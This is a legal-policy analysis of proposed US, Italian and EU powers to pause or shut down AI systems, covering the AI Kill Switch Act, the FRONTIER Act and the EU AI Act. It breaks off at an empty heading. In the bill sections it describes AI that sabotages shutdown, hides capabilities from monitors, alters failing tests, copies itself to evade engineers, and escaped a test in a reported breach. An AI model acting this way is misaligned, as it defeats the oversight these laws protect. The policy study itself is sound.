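On December 2, 2026, Sanders told the Senate that "AI is a national emergency and demands immediate and bold action from Congress." The speech changed no law. Gioino (2026), in *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency*, notes that no vote followed and that only the president can formally declare an emergency under the National Emergencies Act.

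Sanders was pressuring his colleagues. His bill had not moved since the Senate sent it to the Commerce Committee in September, and it will die when the current Congress ends in early January. He plans to reintroduce it in the next Congress, where Democrats will control both chambers after winning the November elections. "I would rather be safe than sorry," he said in the speech (Giella, 2026, *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban*).

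Democratic control improves the bill's chances of a hearing more than its chances of becoming law. Sanders is due to chair the Senate's health, education and labor committee, which could question AI executives about jobs, but the Commerce Committee handled the bill this year. President Trump has opposed strict controls and described AI as a race with China that the United States must win. If he vetoed a pause, supporters would need two-thirds of both chambers to override him.

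Support for a pause has spread beyond progressives. In a December 6 interview, Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat and former CIA analyst, called for an immediate pause on the most advanced models, new data centers and sales of powerful chips to China. Popli (2026) reports in *Slotkin Calls for Pause on Advanced AI Development, Chip Sales to China* that she sees this as an urgent matter of national security. Her proposal covers much of what Sanders put into two separate bills.

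Slotkin also wants a joint House and Senate committee on AI safety, modeled on the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy of 1946. The 1946 committee could send legislation to both chambers, a power that joint committees almost never have, and the law required the Atomic Energy Commission to keep it informed. AI bills now pass through several committees in each chamber, any of which can stall them. A joint committee with the 1946 powers could shorten a pause by writing one bill for both chambers while the pause was running, although each chamber would still have to pass it.

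### How a local moratorium works

Local governments have used these pauses for decades. When a town learns that developers want to build something its zoning code was not written for, it can adopt an interim ordinance that stops new permits while planners study the issue and draft permanent rules. Without the ordinance, developers who heard that restrictions were coming would rush to file applications. In many states, an owner who has a permit and has done substantial work gains a right to finish under the old rules.

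AI developers would have a similar reason to hurry. Congress usually debates a bill in public for months, and a company that expected a pause on training could start its next run early. Both Sanders bills would take effect immediately on enactment, but that could not stop companies from rushing to start runs before the vote.

Under section 65858 of California's Government Code, a city council or county board can adopt an interim ordinance as an urgency measure, without the notice and hearings that a zoning change normally requires. It must find that there is a current and immediate threat to public health, safety or welfare, and that approving more permits would cause that threat. The ordinance can prohibit only land uses that may conflict with a plan or zoning proposal the local government is considering, is studying or intends to study within a reasonable time. Four-fifths of the members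 must vote for it.

The first ordinance lasts 45 days. After a public hearing, the council can extend it by 10 months and 15 days, and later by one more year. Each extension needs another four-fifths vote. Ten days before each deadline, the council must publish a report on what it has done about the problem. After about two years, the ordinance expires and can't be extended again, even if the permanent rules aren't ready.

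Suppose a five-member council bans new data centers on January 4, 2027, and the ban expires on February 18 unless four members vote to extend it. Two members who think the planners are wasting time can block an extension by voting no. Supporters of the pause therefore have to show progress at every deadline, the reverse of their position under S. 4214.

A council can meet such deadlines because its planners already know how to regulate noise, water use and the distance between a building and nearby houses, and they can borrow another town's rules for data centers. Congress has no comparable rules to copy for frontier AI.

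### Local bans and the November ballot measures

Towns and counties in Missouri, Indiana, Georgia, North Carolina and elsewhere have passed temporary bans on data centers since August 2025. By late March 2026, Sen. Bernie Sanders's office counted more than 100 local moratoriums and 12 states with proposals for statewide ones. Good Jobs First, a group that tracks economic development, had counted at least 11 such states, according to Noor.

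Voters added many more restrictions on November 3, 2026. CNBC counted 41 ballot measures on data centers in 10 states, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). Giella counted 47 measures, of which 46 passed. The industry's only victory was in Harwood, North Dakota, according to Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026). The measures restrict construction in various ways, so the totals should not be added to the number of moratoriums.

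Sanders called the results "an unmistakable message" to Congress. They are strong evidence that people object to data centers near their homes, and Gallup found that 70 percent of Americans oppose one in their area. They are weaker evidence of support for pausing AI itself, because many voters were worried about electricity bills, water and air pollution, and people who oppose a local data center can still use AI themselves.

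These bans also have little effect on what AI can do. A company turned away by one county can build in the next, or in another country, and no town can stop a training run somewhere else. Enough local bans could still raise costs and delay new capacity, especially in places with good power connections. But each ban ends or continues according to local politics, regardless of whether anyone has made the models safer.

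### Who needs 60 votes

A pause meant to last until legislation passes must specify what happens if none does. The Senate's rules make that choice unusually important. Opponents of most bills can prolong debate, a tactic called the filibuster, and ending debate takes the votes of 60 of the 100 senators. So 41 senators can block a new law, whether it would extend a pause or end one.

Imagine that Congress passes a pause on large training runs soon after an AI disaster. Three months later the alarm has faded, and 55 senators want to keep the pause until permanent rules are ready, while 45 want it to end. If the statute set a 90-day limit, the 55 need a new law to extend it. They are five short of the 60 votes needed to overcome a filibuster, so developers resume training on day 91 without any rules. If the statute instead keeps the pause in place until a new law ends it, the 45 need the new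 law, and the pause continues because they are 15 votes short.

If instead 45 senators want to keep the pause and 55 want to end it, the 90-day version still lapses, but the open-ended version continues even though most of the Senate wants it over. The table shows the result for every division of the Senate, assuming that all 100 senators vote and that the House and the president accept whatever the Senate passes.

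| Senators who want the pause to continue | If it lapses after 90 days | If it lasts until a new law ends it |
|---|---|---|
| 60 or more | Supporters can extend it | It continues |
| 41 to 59 | It lapses | It continues |
| 40 or fewer | It lapses | Opponents can end it |

In the middle row, the outcome depends only on the default. Most Senate positions on AI would probably fall in that row, because a party rarely holds 60 seats and the issue divides both parties.

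The House and the president make the statute's default harder to change, because either can also block a new law. If the president opposed the pause, supporters of a 90-day version would need 67 senators and two-thirds of the House to extend it. Opponents of an open-ended version would need the same majorities to end it if the president favored the pause.

The default also changes how each side bargains. A company can wait out a 90-day pause at modest cost, so its lobbyists have good reason to delay the permanent law. Under an open-ended pause, the company loses more each month and has a strong reason to accept regulation. The sponsors of S. 4214 clearly want to put that pressure on the industry. But some supporters of a pause would have no reason to compromise, because the deadlock would give them what they want. Mitch Jones of Food and Water Watch, a group that backs the data-center moratorium,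 said it was undecided "if – not how" the industry could ever operate with enough protection for the public.

Congress has let some moratoriums expire and extended others. Its eviction ban expired in July 2020, after 120 days. The Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998 barred new state and local taxes on internet access for three years while a commission studied the subject. Congress extended that ban repeatedly and made it permanent in 2016. From the early 1980s until 2008, Congress renewed restrictions on offshore oil leasing every year by attaching them to spending bills that it had to pass. A temporary pause is more likely to be extended if its supporters can attach the extension to a bill of this kind.

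Supporters of an AI pause could try that with the annual defense bill, but the bill might not pass in time. Congress could instead write a special procedure into the original statute, guaranteeing a vote on an extension before day 90 and limiting debate so that 51 senators could pass it. Congress has limited debate before on trade agreements and on resolutions to end national emergencies. Under this procedure, the 55 senators in the first example would be enough to pass an extension, but the 45 in the second would not. A president could still veto the extension, and a later Senate could change the procedure, since each chamber controls its own rules.

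The Sanders and Casar bill avoids the 60-vote problem by letting the new department end the pause, but it gives that choice largely to the president. Congress could limit the president's control by setting an end date for the pause and an interim safety standard to apply if the department is not ready by then. Development could then resume under some restrictions, so neither side would get everything it wanted by blocking the permanent rules. The drafters would need to write the interim standard before the vote on the pause, while they still had the votes to pass it.

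## Two bills that would create a standing power to shut AI down

Two House bills would give a cabinet secretary a standing emergency power to stop an AI system, so that officials would not have to wait for Congress to vote during a crisis. Sponsors from both parties introduced each bill on July 23, 2026, two days after OpenAI acknowledged its role in the Hugging Face breach. Congress has not passed either bill.

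The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Secretary of Homeland Security act once an AI system has misbehaved in one of several listed ways. The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce act on a forecast that a model could cause a catastrophe. Orders under the Kill Switch Act would generally be easier to issue and harder to end than orders under the FRONTIER Act.

### Which companies the AI Kill Switch Act covers

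H.R. 9917, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), comes from Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican. It covers an AI system if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at prevailing US cloud prices. As computing gets cheaper, companies will be able to do more training without reaching that threshold.

The bill applies to a company that operates such a system, or a product that incorporates one, and offers it to others through a hosted service or something similar. The company and its affiliates must also have earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous calendar year. Both the firm that trained a model and a cloud company that resells it could qualify.

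The revenue test could exclude the newest models. If it counts only a single model's income, a model released in June 2026 would fail because it earned nothing in 2025. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were three days old when the Commerce Department restricted them. A court might instead count income from all of a company's large models, which is surely what the sponsors want. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the part of Homeland Security that would run the scheme, could settle the point. The bill requires it to update both definitions by rule within 90 days of enactment and every year after that.

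### The duty to keep a working off switch

Within the same 90 days, CISA would have to issue rules requiring each covered company to keep the technical ability to do four things:

- stop the system from producing output
- cut off its users
- suspend particular accounts, users or patterns of use that pose a risk
- shut the system down completely

The agency would also have to consider requiring gentler controls, including throttling (slowing the system or limiting its computing power), disabling one capability, and moving customers to a backup or an earlier version. Throttling is not one of the four emergency measures above. The secretary could probably order it anyway, because the bill gives those measures only as examples and allows any action "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident. But a company might not have built the control needed for throttling unless CISA's rules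 had required it.

All these measures apply to a system in use. None of them would clearly stop a training run, and an order could not recall copies of an open-weight model.

### What would trigger an order

The secretary could act after determining that a "covered incident" has occurred outside red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system fail) or other structured testing. There are four kinds:

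- The system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- It does something its developer or operator did not intend, causing at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage.
- It conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- It enters a "loss-of-control scenario."

Only the trigger for deaths and economic damage requires any harm. The loss-of-control trigger is by far the broadest, because it covers any case in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. *AI 'kill switch' bill floated by US House lawmakers* (Rozen, 2026), a Reuters report, describes this as carrying out a risky action the developer did not intend, but the definition does not require any risk. The definition includes examples, such as a system that gains unauthorized access to its own weights, but is not limited to them.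 A coding agent that alters a failing test so that its program appears to work has arguably pursued an unintended goal. The main protection against a shutdown over something that small is the requirement that the response be proportionate.

The bill is much weaker against misuse by people. If someone bypasses a model's safeguards and uses it to plan an attack, the model is doing what its user wants. The secretary might be unable to invoke the bill until the attack had killed 10 people or caused $100 million in damage. Ted Lieu's office presented the bill as an answer to the June dispute over Anthropic's models, in which Commerce "had to awkwardly use an export law." But that dispute concerned a bypass that researchers had demonstrated, and nobody had alleged that the model was pursuing its own goals.

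The exclusion for testing creates a similar problem with the July breach, which the sponsors also cited. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the breach began inside an OpenAI test and involved an unreleased model. The bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, so the government could make a good argument that the agents had left any such environment once they were on Hugging Face's servers. But the bill also excludes "other structured testing" without defining the phrase. The drafters could fix this by ending the exclusion as soon as a system reaches computers outside the test. They would also have to cover unreleased models, since the bill applies only to companies that offer the technology to others.

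### Orders with no end date

The Secretary of Homeland Security would have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence before issuing an order, but would not need their agreement. The bill does not require the Secretary to warn the company or give it a hearing first. After an order, the company would have to preserve the model's weights and operating records, tell users how the order might affect them, and confirm that it had complied. CISA would check compliance through an audit, an inspection or the system's own data.

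A company that objected would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, and the order would stay in force meanwhile. The secretary would have five days to answer, and failure to answer would count as a refusal. The company could also petition the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, within 60 days of the order. The bill does not specify whether the court may suspend the order during the case. Under the usual rules, filing a petition does not suspend an agency's order, but the court can suspend it if the company makes a strong enough case.

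The bill also sets no expiration date for an order and no test for resuming operation, and it does not require the secretary to review the order later. If a company needed three weeks to repair its model, the 48-hour deadline for reconsideration would pass before it could show the repair. It could still ask informally for reconsideration, but the bill would not require the secretary to reply. The company's best legal argument would be that a shutdown is no longer proportionate once the danger has passed, and it would have to bring that argument to court within the 60 days.

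The maximum penalty is $2 million a day for most violations and $20 million a day for violating the emergency provisions, both after notice and a chance for a hearing. A company earning more than $7.3 billion a year from a model would take in more than $20 million a day, so the fine alone might not deter it. The attorney general could also ask a court to enforce the order, and defying a court is far more serious.

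One exception could undermine the duty to keep an off switch. A violation caused by a technical defect does not count if the company corrects the defect within 30 days of discovering it. That is reasonable for a faulty report, but a company whose off switch failed during an emergency could claim the same 30 days.

### The FRONTIER Act's emergency power

H.R. 9925, the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), comes from Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. Most of the bill concerns disclosure, audits and incident reports, but Section 8 would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk."

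The bill defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning. Emergency orders have no revenue test, so they could apply to a laboratory that had never sold anything. Commerce could raise the computing threshold by regulation but could not lower it, even if developers learned to build equally dangerous models with less computation. Because the definition covers a model that "was trained" with more than the threshold, a developer could argue that Commerce must wait until a new training run has passed that point.

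A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve one of three kinds of conduct by the model:

- giving help with a biological, chemical, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon that is not publicly available
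- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evading the control of its developer or user

Commerce could act before any harm occurred, for example on test results showing that a model can help design a pathogen, whereas Homeland Security would need an incident. The word "imminent" limits Commerce less than it seems to, because the bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one. Under a literal reading, a risk can be present today even if the disaster is years away. A judge would probably expect evidence of a nearer disaster, but the definition leaves room for dispute over "imminent", the most important word in the section.

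### How a FRONTIER order would begin and end

Commerce could start with a provisional order, based on a preliminary determination. Commerce would first have to give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the secretary explained in writing that the danger was too imminent to allow this. The order would take effect when the developer received it and last at most 45 days. Commerce could not issue another on the same facts.

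The developer could ask for a hearing within 10 days of receiving the order. Commerce would have to show the developer the information behind the order, prove that adequate evidence supported it, and decide within 30 days of the request. It could then replace the provisional order with a final one lasting 90 days. A final order would need a written finding with facts and reasons. Commerce could renew it any number of times, for up to 90 days each, but each renewal would need a new finding based on the facts at that time.

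Every order would have to list the criteria for lifting it, along with any repairs that could remove the danger. Commerce would have to lift the order once the developer met those criteria or the danger ended for some other reason. The developer could apply to have the order lifted at any time and would get an answer within 14 days. These terms are close to what Perez recommended for emergency orders, and the June letter to Anthropic included almost none of them.

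Court review is the bill's weak point because no court could review a provisional order until Commerce issued a final one, except to hear a claim that the law itself is unconstitutional. If Commerce let the provisional order lapse without issuing a final one, the developer could never challenge the evidence in court. The June restrictions on Fable lasted 18 days, so a repeat under this bill could easily end without court review. After a final order, the developer could sue in the federal trial court in Washington, which would have to move quickly. The lawsuit would not automatically suspend the order, but the judge could suspend it after finding it arbitrary or otherwise unlawful.

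An order would also bind the developer's affiliates and anyone else who knowingly helped it continue the prohibited activity. A cloud company that kept running a suspended model could therefore be liable, which partly solves the problem that no single company controls every part of an AI system. Unless the order provided otherwise, it would also cover modified versions of the model and later models trained largely on the model's output. The civil penalty would be up to $10 million per violation per day. A person who willfully violated an order could also face a $1 million fine and 10 years in prison.

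### The reporting duties behind the orders

Commerce can act only if it learns of the danger. Under the FRONTIER Act, every frontier developer would have to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of having reasonable grounds to believe one had occurred. Such incidents include stolen weights, loss of control of a model, some kinds of deception by a model against its developer, and harm from a catastrophic risk. If someone faced an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer would have to tell law enforcement within 24 hours. The Kill Switch Act allows 15 days for reporting, which is long given that the system may still be running.

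The July breach shows the limits of a deadline that starts when the developer finds out. OpenAI did not know what its agents had done until a week later, so neither deadline would have started before then.

Commerce would have a second source of warning about the largest developers. Only frontier developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to hire a licensed outside organization to assess their safety practices. If the assessors found an imminent catastrophic risk, they would have 72 hours to refer it to the Commerce secretary. The bill gives Commerce no subpoena power for investigating incidents, while the Kill Switch Act lets Homeland Security compel testimony and documents.

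The emergency power would exist as soon as the bill became law, but the warning system would come later. Commerce would have 180 days to set up incident reporting, and the assessments would begin a year or more after enactment.

| | AI Kill Switch Act | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who gives the order | Secretary of Homeland Security | Secretary of Commerce |
| Models covered | More than $100 million of computing | More than 10^26 operations |
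| Trigger | A listed incident has occurred | Imminent risk of a listed catastrophe |
| What an order can stop | A system in use | Development, deployment or internal use |
| How long it lasts | No limit stated | Up to 45 days, then renewable periods of up to 90 days |
| Review by the department | Request within 48 hours, answer within 5 days | Request within 10 days, answer within 30 days |
| Review by a court | Petition within 60 days of the order | Only after a final order |
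| Penalty for defying an order | Up to $20 million a day | Up to $10 million a day per violation, and prison |

### A $150 million accident under each bill

In this hypothetical case, both bills are law. On Monday, March 1, 2027, an AI agent that a software company sells to warehouses starts canceling valid orders. By Wednesday the warehouses have lost $150 million in business, and nobody has been hurt. The agent's model exceeds both computing thresholds, and the company earned more than $500 million from it in 2026.

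Homeland Security could act on Wednesday. The company did not intend the cancellations and the damage exceeds $100 million, so this is a covered incident. The secretary could order the company to suspend the warehouse product or, in principle, to shut down the model for everyone. A complete shutdown would be hard to defend as proportionate if suspending one product stopped the losses. The company might cause the longest delay, because it could wait until March 18 to report an incident it discovered on March 3.

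If the order came on March 3, the company would have until March 5 to ask for reconsideration. A request still unanswered on March 10 would count as denied. The company could also ask the D.C. Circuit directly to suspend the order. Otherwise the agent would stay off until the secretary lifted the order.

Commerce probably could not act under the FRONTIER Act. A canceled warehouse order isn't a weapon, a cyberattack or a theft, and the agent has not evaded anyone's control. The loss is also far below $1 billion, and most of it is lost business, not damage to property. That alone would not prevent Commerce from issuing an order, because an order depends on what might happen next. The company might not even have to report the accident.

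If the agent instead copied itself to other servers and carried on when engineers tried to stop it, Homeland Security would have a further trigger, because the agent would have interfered with a shutdown. The company would have to report a loss of control to Commerce within 72 hours. Commerce could issue a provisional order on March 3 if it judged that the agent might soon cause more than $1 billion in property damage or hurt more than 50 people.

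The company could ask for a hearing that day and would get a decision by April 2. If Commerce then issued a final order, the company could sue for the first time, a month after the shutdown began. If Commerce did nothing, the provisional order would lapse within a week of the decision. A company that never asked for a hearing could resume by April 17, unless Commerce had issued a final order.

### The case for and against these powers

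Supporters of the Kill Switch Act argue that reliable controls would help AI companies as well as the public. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, told Lieu's office that "brakes are the reason cars go fast," because customers will trust riskier work to systems that someone can stop. The sponsors also cite an AI Policy Institute poll that found 86 percent of voters supported a guaranteed shutdown capability. As the sponsors describe it, the poll is evidence that voters support requiring companies to have an off switch, but weaker evidence that they want the Homeland Security secretary to control it.

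An order could also harm customers who have done nothing wrong. TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026) raises the problem of business continuity for companies that depend on a model. CISA would have to consider backup systems and the risk to critical infrastructure when writing its rules, but the emergency section does not mention either. Foreign customers also worry about a "kill switch" on American technology. Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) cites a Reuters report that Secretary of State Marco Rubio had asked diplomats to push back on such talk. A law with that name, and no limit on how long an order lasts, would make the diplomats' job harder.

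The secretary must find that a covered incident has occurred, and a court can review that finding. Charles (2026), in *Skynet Panic or Power Grab?*, therefore overstates the power when he objects from the right that the government could shut down AI "on a whim." But the loss-of-control definition is loose enough to give his objection some force. Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, warn that it remains "dangerously unclear" who would order a shutdown, what it would shut off, and when it would be justified.

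If Congress passed both bills, it would be even less clear who could order a shutdown. The FRONTIER Act would make section 8 the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Another law could authorize such an order only if it expressly referred to section 8, and the Kill Switch Act does not. A company under a Homeland Security order could argue that only Commerce had the power to issue it. Homeland Security would reply that it was responding to a past incident, not an imminent risk, but an escaped AI system would usually involve both.

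The same clause would limit a repeat of the June export order, though perhaps only slightly. Commerce justified that order by citing foreign military-intelligence uses, and it could do so again. The developer would then have to prove that fear of a catastrophe was a substantial part of the real reason.

Another objection is that a threshold of 10 or 50 deaths comes too late. This is true of the Kill Switch Act when people misuse a model, but its other triggers would allow action before anyone is hurt. The FRONTIER Act doesn't require any deaths, but officials must predict a very large disaster. Early signs of danger are often ambiguous, and a secretary who had seen only a small incident might struggle to justify a final order in court, as Salazar did with the drilling moratorium. A better law would combine the Kill Switch Act's triggers for concealment and resistance to shutdown with the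 FRONTIER Act's time limits. Officials could then act on weaker evidence because a mistaken order would soon end.

Even some supporters want more. Connor Leahy of ControlAI, a group that campaigns against superintelligence, called the Kill Switch Act a great step but wanted further work on the risk of human extinction. In the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat who cosponsors both bills, called the situation "a four-alarm fire" and the FRONTIER Act "not perfect." He argued that Congress needed a bill that could pass.

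### Where the bills stand

The Kill Switch Act was still in the House Homeland Security Committee in late November. The bill tracker PRIA lists 11 cosponsors who had joined by October 5, including two Republicans, Moran and Anna Paulina Luna of Florida. On November 18, House Democrats elected Lieu chair of their caucus, the party's fourth-highest post in the House. He wants to pass the bill in the lame-duck session, before the next Congress starts in January.

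The FRONTIER Act has five cosponsors and has had no vote, according to PRIA's *FRONTIER Act* entry. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but that none had reached the House floor by September 17.

A dispute over state law could delay the FRONTIER Act's emergency power. The bill would stop states from imposing new obligations on AI developers for catastrophic risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting. Lieu has said he would reject federal standards that limit how strict state rules can be. On November 19, Trahan published an outline that would let states keep more protective laws, but Broadband Breakfast reported a week later that no new bill text had followed.

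The Kill Switch Act contains no such limit on the states, so it avoids that dispute. Both bills, like the Sanders and Casar bill, will expire in early January unless Congress passes them first.

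## Suspension powers in Italy, the European Union, the United Kingdom and South Korea

Three years before the Commerce Department cut off Anthropic's models, Italy used a privacy law to take ChatGPT offline for about a month. Since then, the European Union has given its officials the power to pull AI models from the market, and British MPs have proposed letting a minister shut down data centers. South Korea has had an emergency shutdown provision since 2020.

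### How Italy took ChatGPT offline

On March 20, 2023, ChatGPT had a data breach involving users' conversations and subscribers' payment information, according to AGI's *"Raccolta illecita di dati", dal Garante stop a ChatGPT* (2023). Ten days later, the president of Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. The breach prompted the order, but most of the grounds concerned how ChatGPT worked. The Garante saw no legal basis for collecting people's data to train the model. A later decision in the same case, Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento 2 novembre 2024 n. 755* (2024), adds that ChatGPT gave inaccurate information and had no age check, although OpenAI intended it for users over 13.

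The Garante relied on Article 58(2)(f) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. The article lets a data protection authority limit or ban the processing of personal data, temporarily or permanently. It does not mention AI, but a chatbot cannot answer without processing what users type, so a ban on processing effectively bans the service. The order took effect when OpenAI received it and gave the company 20 days to report its response, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory.

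OpenAI blocked users in Italy and kept ChatGPT running elsewhere. Anthropic did not have that option in June 2026, because the US order depended on nationality, not location. Italy's order was also narrow, and Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which ran on an OpenAI model, stayed available there.

The Garante's internal rules allow its president to act alone in an emergency. The order then lapses unless the full four-member board confirms it within a month, according to Il Foglio (2023). The president issued the ChatGPT order within days of the breach, and the board confirmed it on April 8, after a video meeting with OpenAI's executives.

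### The conditions for ChatGPT's return

On April 11 the board agreed to suspend the ban if, by the end of the month, OpenAI met the seven conditions in Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023). OpenAI had to publish an explanation of how it used personal data for training, and show it to Italian users before they registered or returned. People in Italy, including those who had never used ChatGPT, had to be able to object to that use and to have false information about them corrected or deleted. OpenAI could no longer cite its contract with users as the legal basis for training on their data, and if it relied on its "legitimate interest" instead, it had to let them opt out. It also had to ask users their age and turn away anyone who gave an age under 18.

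ChatGPT returned on April 28. OpenAI could meet the conditions quickly because they mostly required new notices, forms and settings. It did not have to retrain the model or prove it was safe.

After the service returned, OpenAI still had to run an information campaign in the Italian media by May 15 and submit a plan for stronger age checks by May 31. In November 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million, alleging, among other violations, that it had not carried out the campaign. A regulator has the most leverage while the service is offline, so it should require the conditions it cares about most to be met before the service reopens.

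### Why a court annulled the fine

OpenAI challenged the fine, and a judge in Rome annulled it on March 18, 2026. The judgment, Tribunale di Roma (2026), depended on which country's regulator could punish OpenAI. Under the GDPR, a company with a main office in one EU country generally answers to that country's authority for conduct that affects several countries. OpenAI had no recognized EU base when Italy imposed the ban, so each national authority could act within its own territory. On February 15, 2024, less than three weeks after the Garante opened its penalty case, the Irish authority recognized OpenAI's Dublin subsidiary as its EU base.

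The Garante argued that it could still punish violations that OpenAI had completed before that date. The judge disagreed, holding that the Garante had opened the case lawfully but should have transferred it to Ireland once OpenAI had a base there. Otherwise, a court would have to decide what kind of violation had occurred before it knew which regulator could investigate. The judge did not decide whether OpenAI had broken the law.

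The ruling affects what Italy could do in future, though it did not overturn the 2023 ban. The judge noted that Article 66 of the GDPR still lets a national authority take urgent provisional measures against a company based in another EU country. Those measures apply only on the authority's own territory and last no more than three months. Italy could therefore stop ChatGPT again in an emergency, but it would need other European regulators to cooperate to keep the service offline beyond that.

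### What the ban did to Italian programmers

*The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), by the economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky, compared the hourly output of more than 8,000 professional users of GitHub, a site where programmers share code, in Italy and other European countries. Italian output fell by about 50 percent in the first two business days after the ChatGPT ban and then recovered. Data on Google searches and traffic on Tor, a network that hides a user's location, suggest that output recovered because many Italians had found ways around the block.

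The economists' later paper, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), makes that drop harder to interpret. Using daily data on more than 36,000 users, they found that without ChatGPT, less experienced programmers briefly produced more and better code, while experienced programmers became less productive on routine tasks. The ban disrupted some people's work, but the 50 percent figure is a poor guide to the cost of a longer pause. Businesses relied on AI far less in April 2023 than they do now, which would tend to make a halt today more expensive.

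### The order against DeepSeek

The Garante used the same power against DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, on January 30, 2025. It had asked two DeepSeek companies what data they collected and where they stored it. They replied that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. The Garante found this answer completely inadequate and ordered them to immediately stop processing Italians' data.

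The order against DeepSeek was much less effective than the one against OpenAI. DeepSeek's app had disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian stores the day before the order, so the order did not cause its removal. People who had installed the app could keep using it, and the website remained reachable. In June 2025 Italy's competition authority opened its own investigation into whether DeepSeek adequately warned users about false answers, which suggests that the service was still available in Italy.

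OpenAI wanted to do business in Europe, so it had good reason to cooperate. DeepSeek denied that the Garante had authority over it, and the Garante had no easy way to make a company in Hangzhou comply. DeepSeek's main models are also open-weight, so other companies could host them for Italians whatever DeepSeek did.

### The EU AI Act's powers over risky systems

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, contains suspension powers written for AI. It treats AI systems much like other products. Each member country appoints market surveillance authorities, which check products on sale and can order unsafe ones off the market.

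Article 79 of the EU AI Act applies when a national authority has good reason to think that an AI system threatens people's health, safety or fundamental rights. If an evaluation finds that the system also breaks the act, the authority must order the company to correct, withdraw or recall it within 15 working days at most. If the company fails to act, the authority must restrict or ban the system in its own country while the other EU countries and the European Commission consider the case. The restriction or ban counts as justified if none of them objects within three months of being notified. If one does, Article 81 gives the Commission six months from the notification to decide whether every country must follow or the first country must withdraw its measure. Both periods are shorter for AI practices that the act prohibits outright.

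Article 80 stops companies from avoiding the stricter rules by labeling their own products as low-risk. Article 82 is more useful for a pause because it covers high-risk systems that are dangerous even though they comply with the act. The authority can require measures to remove the danger without proving a violation. "High-risk" refers to a system's use, such as screening job applicants or controlling medical equipment, and has little to do with the underlying model's capabilities.

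Article 26(5) of the act also requires a deployer (a customer using a high-risk system) to suspend use if it has reason to think that following the instructions could create such a risk, and to inform the supplier and the authority. This partly answers Perez's complaint that customers have no say beyond their own use, because their reports may lead the authority to stop the system for everyone. Article 14 separately requires that people overseeing a high-risk system be able to halt it with "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure." Perez criticizes this rule for not specifying who may press the button and when.

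### The Commission's power to withdraw a model

Article 93 of the EU AI Act comes closest to a frontier AI pause. It lets the Commission request that the provider of a general-purpose model "restrict the making available on the market, withdraw or recall the model." Although the Act calls this a request, Article 101 lets the Commission fine a provider that ignores it up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

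The clause on withdrawal requires only that the measure be "necessary and appropriate." To make a company reduce a systemic risk, the Commission must first have evaluated the model and found a "serious and substantiated concern," but the withdrawal clause does not repeat that condition. The EU's courts would therefore have to decide how much evidence the Commission needs for a withdrawal. The article does not limit how long a withdrawal lasts or list what must happen before the model returns. The Commission may negotiate with the company first, and it can close the case by making the company's promises binding in a formal decision. A dispute like the one over Fable could end this way.

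The Commission would still have trouble using Article 93 against a training run or a prototype like the one involved in the Hugging Face breach, because the AI Act generally excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. The act also does not require developers to build a complete off switch into their models. CSIS notes that California's SB 1047, which would have required one, went well beyond anything negotiators considered for the AI Act.

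Article 93 and the national procedures in Articles 79 to 82 have applied since August 2, 2026. Companies that released general-purpose models before August 2025 have until August 2027 to make them comply with the act, so the Commission has a clearer basis for acting against newer models.

The rules for high-risk systems were also due to start in August 2026, but in May the EU's institutions agreed to postpone them through the Digital Omnibus on AI, a set of amendments that the Commission had proposed in November 2025. The rules now start in December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and in August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The delay covers the deployer's duty to suspend use and the stop button requirement. Articles 80 and 82 will also have little use until the rules start, because both depend on a system being high-risk. For now, the EU can therefore act more easily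 against a frontier model than against a dangerous hiring tool, although authorities can already use Article 79 against violations of rules in force, such as the ban on AI that manipulates people into harming themselves.

### The British shutdown amendment

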